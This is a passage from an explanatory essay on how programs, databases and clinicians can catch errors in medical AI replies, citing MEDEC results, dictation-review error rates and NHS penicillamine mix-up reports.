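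A program can also check the reply. If the model recommends amoxicillin, the program looks up the drug, finds that it is a penicillin and compares this with the patient's allergy list. This would catch a model that had overlooked the anaphylaxis. It would not help if the list contained "penicillamine" instead of "penicillin", because the program would then find no conflict with amoxicillin.

A database could also flag an invented syndrome, though a missing entry is weak evidence, since the disease may be new or the database incomplete. And it holds no information about whether this woman's X-ray showed consolidation. (The repair rule in *CXR-ContraBench* also acts on finished answers, but it relies on that test's format.)

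Keeping error detection separate from correction is probably wise. In *MEDEC*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate model at detecting errors in clinical notes but the worst at correcting them, while o1-preview ranked fourth at detection and first at correction. These models are from 2024, but newer models could also be better at one task than the other.

The clinician is the last check, and the closest figures on how well this works come from dictated notes. *For the record*, a review of speech software in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

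Errors that begin with false input are probably harder to catch than dictation errors. A doctor who reviews a dictated note can often remember what the patient said. But if the record wrongly lists "no drug allergies" and the model recommends amoxicillin, the reply is consistent with the record, so nothing on the screen looks wrong. A direct test would be to give doctors replies based on true and false versions of the same record, then count the errors they catch and the good advice they reject.

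NHS England found 315 relevant reports of penicillamine mix-ups over three years. One patient died, and NHS England credits healthcare staff with spotting the problem in the others before it became clinically significant, although the same reports also mention patients who had rashes and anaphylaxis. People mostly report the mix-ups they notice, so 314 out of 315 is not the rate at which staff catch them.

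Checking objections also takes time. If a doctor needs one minute for each, reviewing the 65 objections in the first example takes about four minutes for every real error found. That time is well spent on a decisive fact such as a penicillin allergy, but not on a minor one.
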